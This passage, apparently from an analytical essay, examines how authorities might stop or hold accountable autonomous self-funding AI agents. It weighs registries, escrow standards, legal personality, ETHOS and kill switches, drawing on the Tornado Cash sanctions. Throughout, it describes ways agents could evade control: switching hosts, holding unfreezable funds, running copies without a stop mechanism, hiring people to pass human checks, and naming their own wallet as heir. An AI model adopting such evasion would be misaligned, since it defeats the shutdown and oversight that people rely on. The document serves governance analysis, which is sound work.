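| A machine | The host | In 2022 the German company Hetzner cut off about 1,000 machines that maintained the Solana blockchain. Solana kept running | Operators who had broken no law had to find new servers |
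| A TEE that customers trust | The chip maker | After researchers broke Intel's TEE in 2018, Intel's checking service marked unpatched machines as out of date | Every program on an affected machine loses credibility until the owner updates it |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Circle froze about $75,000 in Tornado Cash addresses in 2022. Its rival Tether declined to act without a request from the authorities | Lawful depositors couldn't withdraw their money |
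| A way to turn crypto into dollars | Exchanges | Some blocked transactions involving Tornado Cash | People can receive tainted coins without asking for them |
| Publicity | Social media companies | In June 2025 X suspended Pump.fun, where Spore.fun's agents launched their tokens, and the makers of ElizaOS | Customers lost a channel for news and help |
| A model | Hosting sites | In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on offensive forum posts | Researchers lost the easiest source, though other copies remained |
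| Contracts that handle its money | Whoever can update them | In 2023 the company Oasis obeyed an English court order and used its control over its contracts to take back stolen crypto | Customers learned that the company could move their money too |

The most direct way to stop an agent is through its host, but the host is also the easiest part to replace. Hu and Rong expect agents to move between machines on compute networks as prices and availability change, which would make them hard to shut down centrally. As with Ethereum's builders, one willing host is enough to keep an agent running, provided the agent has a backup. Hetzner could remove so many Solana machines at once because their operators had all picked the same cheap company, and agents may well cluster at one host in the same way.

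Chip makers are much harder to replace, because only a few companies make processors with suitable TEEs. Intel could stop vouching for Bob's processor if it knew the agent was running on it. This would affect customers' trust in the agent only if they checked, and it would also hurt Bob's other customers. The 2018 case was ordinary security maintenance, not an attempt to stop a particular program.

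Even an agent that keeps its savings in ether, which Circle can't freeze, would have to convert its x402 income quickly, because customers mostly pay in USDC. Exchanges can also affect an agent, even though it doesn't need dollars, because Bob needs them to pay his electricity company. If his exchange rejects coins that came from the agent, he has a good reason to stop renting to it.

Acting against an address can also hurt people who never dealt with the agent. Shortly after the 2022 sanctions, someone sent small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to well-known people's wallets, and the lending site Aave locked out some of the recipients. The Fifth Circuit noted that someone could become liable for a transfer they didn't know about or agree to. Lawful depositors could ask the Treasury for a license to retrieve their money, but they had to identify themselves, which many had used the service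 to avoid.

Anyone who can update a contract can target a single account, as Oasis did with the person who had robbed the Wormhole bridge. Bittensor's foundation acted much less precisely when it froze every transfer. An agent that uses only unchangeable contracts avoids the risk of being targeted through an update.

### Did legal action really have no effect?

Hu and Rong argue that punishment and sanctions had "no causal purchase on the running code" of Tornado Cash. This is right for the pools, because the developers had given up control of them two years before the sanctions, so even a cooperative defendant couldn't have obeyed an order to shut them down. The Fifth Circuit relied on the same fact.

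Ethereum's users could in principle reach the pools if enough of them agreed to change the ledger itself. They changed it in 2016 to take back money stolen from an early investment fund called The DAO. People who objected kept the old record, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Nobody tried this with Tornado Cash, and Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that the computers maintaining Ethereum's record were rejecting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

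If the government wanted fewer people to use Tornado Cash, its sanctions largely worked, even though they later turned out to be unlawful. Deterrence is aimed at people, and people responded within days. Hu and Rong mention that intermediaries complied and use fell, but they still treat the survival of the code as proof that deterrence failed, which goes too far.

Their argument is stronger if it is only about punishing individuals. Use had already been low for almost two years when the Dutch court convicted Pertsev, and neither study found that imprisoning a developer had a separate effect. The strength of the argument also depends on what the authorities need. Three hundred deposits a week is a big improvement if they want to keep ordinary people away from a money-laundering service, but cutting activity by three-quarters would not be enough if the system were an AI agent attacking hospitals.

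### Could authorities starve an agent?

A smart contract has no running costs. Ethereum's validators store it with the rest of the ledger, and whoever uses it pays the fee. If nobody used the Tornado Cash pools for ten years, they would still work for the next person.

An agent that has to keep running a model needs money every week. The agent described earlier that writes product descriptions earns $160 a week and spends $146. If it lost 74% of its business, as Tornado Cash lost 74% of its deposits, its income would drop to about $42. Most of its costs would drop in proportion, but it would still owe $25 for its server, so it would spend about $56 and lose roughly $15 a week. With $30 in reserve, it would run out of money in two weeks, without anyone having to find the server or break into the TEE.

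Savings make an agent much harder to stop. The $114,072 that Spore.fun's original agent held would pay for 13 years of running MiniMax's model nonstop, if the agent could spend all of it. Authorities would have to target the money. That would be easy if the agent held USDC, but if it held ether, they would have to persuade hosts and exchanges to refuse the ether.

An agent could also save money by shutting down until conditions improve, but a stopped program can't restart itself. The agent would have to keep a cheap server running or rely on a person to restart it, and investigators could look for either.

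So a self-funding agent is easier to stop with sanctions than a smart contract, as long as it depends on customers who have a reason to obey the law. Online shops would probably stop buying from a sanctioned agent, just as most people stopped using Tornado Cash. But sanctions wouldn't cut off the income of an agent that lived by fraud or by draining faulty smart contracts, because it wouldn't need willing customers. Authorities would have to cut off its machines or stop it from spending its money.

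## Proposals for governing decentralized AI

The sanctions on Tornado Cash reduced its use because the companies around it complied with them. Some researchers would write rules into the software that AI agents use, so that control doesn't depend on anyone's compliance. Others would give each agent a legal owner or an insurer, or impose duties on the companies that supply its servers, chips and money.

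| Proposal | What it requires | Gap it addresses | How to get round it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry (ERC-8004) | Agents register and collect reviews | Accountability | Stay unregistered, or fake the reviews | Live since January 2026, with few verifiable reviews |
| Held payments (ERC-8183) | A contract holds the customer's money until an evaluator approves the work | Incapacitation, in part | Take payment directly, or pick a friendly evaluator | Draft, with little known use |
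| Algorithmic Corporation | A company owned by people and run by AI stands behind the agent | Accountability | Never set up the company | None known |
| Legal personality with a bond or insurance | Victims can sue the agent, which must have money set aside | Accountability, and incapacitation if courts can seize its funds | Keep the money out of courts' reach | None known |
| ETHOS | Registration, risk tiers, revocable certificates and insurance | Both | Use a host that ignores certificates | Untested |
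| Upstream duties | Hosts, chip makers and stablecoin issuers cut off harmful agents | Incapacitation | Find a supplier that won't | Partly in force |
| Emergency stop | A person or an automatic test can halt the agent | Incapacitation | Run a copy without the stop | Some projects, including Spore.fun |
| Inheritance | Every agent has a human owner and an heir | Accountability | Invent an owner | Fictional |
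| Official guidance on agents | Organizations control the agents they deploy | Neither | Deploy anonymously | Voluntary |

### Rules that punish and rules that prevent

Hu and Rong want governance of decentralized AI to rely less on rules backed by penalties, such as speed limits, and more on constraints that directly block unwanted behavior, as a concrete barrier between lanes stops even a driver who can't read road signs. They use two terms from the philosopher John Searle to explain why.

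A regulative rule governs something people could do anyway, and someone punishes them if they break it. A constitutive rule defines what counts as doing it. For example, moving a rook diagonally doesn't count as a chess move, so there is nothing to punish. Ethereum already works this way, so when Eve ordered a transfer of Alice's ether without Alice's signature, the transfer didn't happen.

A rule built into a protocol, the shared technical rules of a network, is constitutive because it applies whenever someone tries to act, without anyone having to carry it out. A safety assessment isn't constitutive, even if it happens early, because a developer still has to carry it out. Lawmakers would deal with the people who build blockchains and chips, who are fewer and easier to find than the operators of agents.

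Hu and Rong also argue that only code can regulate decentralized AI directly. This is overstated, since deposits in Tornado Cash fell 74% after an ordinary legal order. Code also controls only what passes through it, so a blockchain can block an agent's payment but can't stop the agent from sending a phishing email.

### ERC-8004: a register of agents

An ERC is a proposed standard for Ethereum applications. Nobody has to follow one. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries:

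- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a link to a file that describes what it does and how to reach it.
- **Reputation.** Customers post scores and can attach evidence, such as proof that they paid.
- **Validation.** An agent can ask for a check on its work. The validator might rerun the job or examine a TEE's attestation, and then posts a result from 0 to 100.

Hu and Rong see this as an answer to the accountability gap that is built into the system, because an agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation there. But the registry identifies a wallet rather than a person. Heron, who sold Alice a graphics card that didn't exist, could register his agent without giving his name. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, each registration is a transferable token, so he could also buy an established agent and inherit its good reviews.

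Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard warns that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation, and that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. It leaves filtering reviewers to other services.

Reviews so far offer little protection. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, where more than 98% of feedback records included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each network, one perfect score could lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100. Heron could supply that score from a second wallet.

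*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the validation registry, which could provide better evidence, because it was barely in use in the spring. Ethereum's standards site still listed ERC-8004 as a draft in April 2026, although the standard's contracts had been running since January.

### ERC-8183: payment after approval

A customer cheated through x402 can't get a refund. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a contract that holds the customer's money until someone approves the work. Suppose Alice's agent wants a document translated for 50 USDC:

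1. Alice's agent creates a job on the contract. It names Dan's agent as the provider, Carol as the evaluator and Friday as the deadline.
2. They agree on the price, and the contract takes 50 USDC from Alice's wallet.
3. Dan's agent translates the document and submits a fingerprint of the result.
4. Carol checks the translation and marks the job complete.
5. The contract pays Dan the 50 USDC, minus any fee.

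Alice can't take the money back once the contract holds it, and Dan can't get it without Carol's approval. If Carol rejects the translation, the contract refunds Alice.

For her next job, Alice's agent adds a hook, an extra contract that can block a step. This hook blocks funding for any provider whose ERC-8004 score is below 80. When the agent tries to hire Heron's agent, which has a score of 35, the funding step fails. The 50 USDC stays in Alice's wallet without anyone having to identify or report Heron.

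This protection is useful to customers who want it, but it gives the public little control over Heron. The client decides whether to use a hook and which one. The client can also be the evaluator, so two criminals could approve each other's jobs. Heron's agent keeps running after the refusal and can still sell through x402.

Hu and Rong call ERC-8183 a response to the incapacitation gap because it requires approval before payment. But withholding payment for one job falls far short of stopping an agent.

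Honest providers face risks too. If Carol does nothing by Friday, anyone can trigger a refund to Alice, even if Dan's translation was perfect. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work, and the standard has no appeal process. They suggest using reputation or stake to choose evaluators for expensive jobs.

Ethereum's site still marked ERC-8183 as a draft in November 2026. In the online discussion of the proposal, one participant welcomed a project as the first production use they knew of and said other evaluators were still running on a test network.

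### Who is bound, and who writes the rules?

Both standards bind only the agents that use them. Hu and Rong acknowledge this and propose attaching the rules to something every agent needs. For instance, a compute network could refuse to rent a machine to any agent without a verifiable identity. That would be a much stronger rule than a voluntary register, but compute networks don't currently impose it. On Akash, owners can bid on a job from anyone with a funded wallet.

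An agent could also move to a blockchain with looser rules. Hu and Rong reply that getting a fairly small number of builders to cooperate is easier than finding countless anonymous operators. They are probably right, although a single builder that refuses would leave agents a way out. Titan, for example, kept including Tornado Cash transactions after other large builders had stopped. Moving to another blockchain would hurt an agent that sells translations, because its customers might not follow, but it wouldn't hurt an agent that drains faulty contracts in the same way, because that agent has no customers.

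The objection I expect to last longest is about the power of the people who write Ethereum standards. Nobody elected them, whereas a builder who installs fire exits required by law is doing work that an elected legislature authorized. One of them, Davide Crapis, is an author of both ERC-8004 and ERC-8183.

The sample code published with ERC-8183 lets an administrator replace the contract's code and set fees of up to 100% of a payment. The fee applies when the evaluator approves the work, so an administrator could raise it after Dan had delivered his translation and keep all 50 USDC. The standard doesn't require these powers, and a careful developer would limit them.

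The sample also omits the standard's requirement that customers state the price they expect when they pay, which is meant to stop the provider from raising it at the last moment. Without this check, the sample's code doesn't prevent such an increase.

Hu and Rong set four conditions that protocol rules must meet to be ethically acceptable. ERC-8183 meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | What it means | ERC-8183 as published |
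|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Those who set the rules have accepted authority to do so | Four people wrote it. Others can comment, but no public body approved it |
| Contestability | People can challenge bad rules and get them changed | No appeal against an evaluator, though an administrator can change the sample code |
| Transparency | The code is public, and so is a readable account of its values and trade-offs | Largely met, with the main risks listed |
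| Non-domination | Nobody can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others | Not met by the sample code, because of the administrator |

Contestability and non-domination are hard to achieve together. If nobody can change a contract, nobody can correct an unjust rule in it, and if somebody can, that person has power over everyone who uses it. Hu and Rong suggest rules that expire after a set time and procedures for upgrading contracts. They also point to DAOs, where a few token holders usually have most of the votes, and to Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources.

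They conclude that no existing proposal meets all four conditions. A legislature could supply the missing legitimacy, for instance by requiring exchanges to deal only with registered agents. That would be ordinary regulation of identifiable companies, with the protocol used to carry it out. This seems to me the more promising version of their idea.

### Companies, bonds and insurance for agents

Courts treat an organization as a legal person even though it has no body, and Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to adapt this approach to AI. As Hu and Rong describe the proposal, it addresses the problem that it is hard to tell which AI did something when AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. It would create the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs operate.

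If Heron's agent had belonged to an A-corp, Alice could have sued the company without first tracing Heron through an exchange, and a court could have ordered the company to pay her. But if the agent ran in a TEE, nobody could update it, and it paid its own rent from its own wallet, Heron could not stop it even after appearing in court. Hu and Rong make the same point about A-corps generally. The company gives plaintiffs someone to sue, but whether anyone can shut down the agent depends on how its software was built.

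A government could require a working off switch before registering an A-corp. This would close the incapacitation gap for every agent whose owner registers. Heron wouldn't register unless customers or exchanges refused to deal with agents that had no company behind them.

Qu and colleagues consider giving the agent itself limited legal personality. Victims could sue it, courts could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They give practical reasons for this and don't suggest that the agent should have human rights.

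They also recognize that people could abuse this. If only the agent is liable, Heron can launch it, collect its profits and leave Alice to sue a program that has no money. They would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and still hold liable anyone who substantially helps or profits from it, especially someone who left out required safeguards.

A bond alone would cover little of the losses from a large fraud. If Heron's agent posted $10,000 and then cheated 100 buyers out of $4,000 each, every buyer would get back $100. Insurance could pay out more, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent before covering it. But the agent that writes product descriptions makes a profit of only $14 a week, so a premium above $728 a year would exceed that. Requiring insurance would drive some honest agents out of business, while fraudulent ones would operate without it.

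### ETHOS

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious of these schemes, ETHOS, which combines a registry, a regulator, a court and an insurance system. Two of the five authors work for Gemach DAO, a crypto organization.

ETHOS would register agents worldwide on a blockchain and sort them into four tiers by risk. It would ban agents with unacceptable risk, such as those used for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as those that diagnose patients, would need audits, a registered legal entity and insurance. Moderate-risk agents, such as customer-service bots, would need insurance and lighter checks. Makers could certify low-risk agents themselves.

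An agent that passed its checks would receive a certificate in the form of a token that, unlike an ERC-8004 registration, can't be sold. Outside data services would report how the agent performs. Validators would stake tokens to vouch for those reports, and a smart contract could cancel the certificate if the agent broke the rules. A DAO would set the standards, and experts would get more votes on their own subjects.

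A weakness of ETHOS is that canceling an agent's certificate doesn't by itself stop the agent. Chaffer and colleagues write that smart contracts could freeze an agent's deployment, but a contract can't turn off the server running the agent. The host's software would have to check the certificate and shut the agent down, so ETHOS depends on hosts choosing to take part or on a law that makes them.

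ETHOS's audit trail would permanently record every decision an agent makes, along with the raw data behind it, such as medical records. Chaffer and colleagues propose encrypting sensitive material and limiting who can read it, but a permanent record is still hard to reconcile with European privacy law, which often lets people have their data erased.

They describe the framework as conceptual, say that parts of it may not work together, and suggest a pilot in a field such as finance. The framework also requires countries to agree on ethical standards. ERC-8004 requires much less and still has few reviews backed by evidence.

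### Duties on suppliers

Qu and colleagues propose changing an agent's environment rather than targeting the agent directly. They suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how programs rent machines on their own, adding costs for fully automated customers, and using tests that distinguish people from software.

A cloud company could notice a customer that opens a new server every week and never logs in by hand, but it would notice much less if an agent rented one server from each of ten companies. Extra costs would also fall on legitimate programs. Agents could get around tests meant to confirm that a user is human by hiring people to pass them, and Qu and colleagues themselves describe a site, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people.

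Hosts in the EU and stablecoin issuers such as Circle already have duties of this kind. Lawmakers could extend them to issuers and hosts that now act only when asked. Most of the work would be deciding who can order a freeze and how an innocent wallet owner can appeal.

Chip makers are a more doubtful target for regulation, because attestation doesn't check what a program does. A rule requiring them to attest only agents with an off switch would be hard for agents to evade, but it would also let a few companies decide which private programs people can run. Hu and Rong warn that such suppliers may be less accountable to the public than regulators are.

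### Emergency stops

Before launching an agent, developers can build in a way to stop it. The developer of Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that its kill switch stops an agent whose market value falls for two weeks. Another interviewee wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, and a third described a group that could jointly freeze an agent.

An automatic stop responds only to what its designer chose to measure. Spore.fun's weekly test would remove an agent that lost its investors' interest, but it might never remove one running a profitable fraud.

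Giving people control over independent agents lets those people interfere, which is the problem such agents are supposed to solve. Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma and ask for safeguards that people could revoke.

The developer can resolve part of the dilemma by separating the power to halt the program from the power to spend from its wallet, since investors mostly fear that someone will take their money. Five unrelated people could share the halting key, with any three able to use it. They could still halt the program and make demands before restarting it, so it should return deposits automatically if a halt lasts too long.

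A stop mechanism can't shut down copies of an agent that don't have it. An interviewee pointed out that it is very hard to prove that a stopped agent won't start again somewhere else.

### When the owner dies

An agent that pays its own running costs can keep running after the person who launched it dies. It can also keep running after its owner loses the key, or after the members of a DAO that owns it stop voting. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this problem through a fictional Ethereum standard, dated February 20, 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir.

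When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool. Hu and Fangting then tested their design in a game of attacks and defenses, using language models to help play both sides.

In the first attack, a thief bribed the people who certify deaths and received a living owner's agents. A thief could also hide an owner's death and keep the agent's income. Worse, a contract that hands over a valuable agent when a particular person dies gives the recipient a reason to kill that person. More certifiers and longer waiting periods helped, but each fix added another institution that people had to trust.

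In the last attack, an agent obeyed every rule. It hired people to pass the identity checks, set up a fake human owner and named its own wallet as the heir. Hu and Fangting found no final defense against this, because each defense was a stronger test of humanity that the agent could try to pass. They also note that an owner could choose not to adopt the standard.

The thought experiment can't show how likely these attacks are, but it does show that transferring an agent when its owner dies is more dangerous than stopping it. A simpler rule would shut an agent down unless its owner signs a message every 90 days. Nobody would need to certify a death, and an owner who fell ill would lose some income but keep the agent. The rule would suit people who want to run agents responsibly, who are probably also the people who forget to make plans for them.

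### Official guidance on agents

Government guidance on AI agents has mostly addressed organizations that deploy them openly. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organizations limit what an agent can access, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and inform its users. The following month, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards that includes work on how agents prove their identity and what they have permission to do.

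This advice would help a company whose agent books travel. Limits on spending and access might have prevented several of the wallet losses described earlier, including Grok's.

Hu and Rong criticize an earlier NIST framework for managing AI risk because it assumes that someone identifiable runs the system and can change it. The newer guidance makes the same assumption, which is reasonable for most agents in use today. An anonymous operator like Heron could ignore all of it. Identity standards could still affect him indirectly if shops, exchanges and hosts began turning away agents that couldn't show who was responsible for them.
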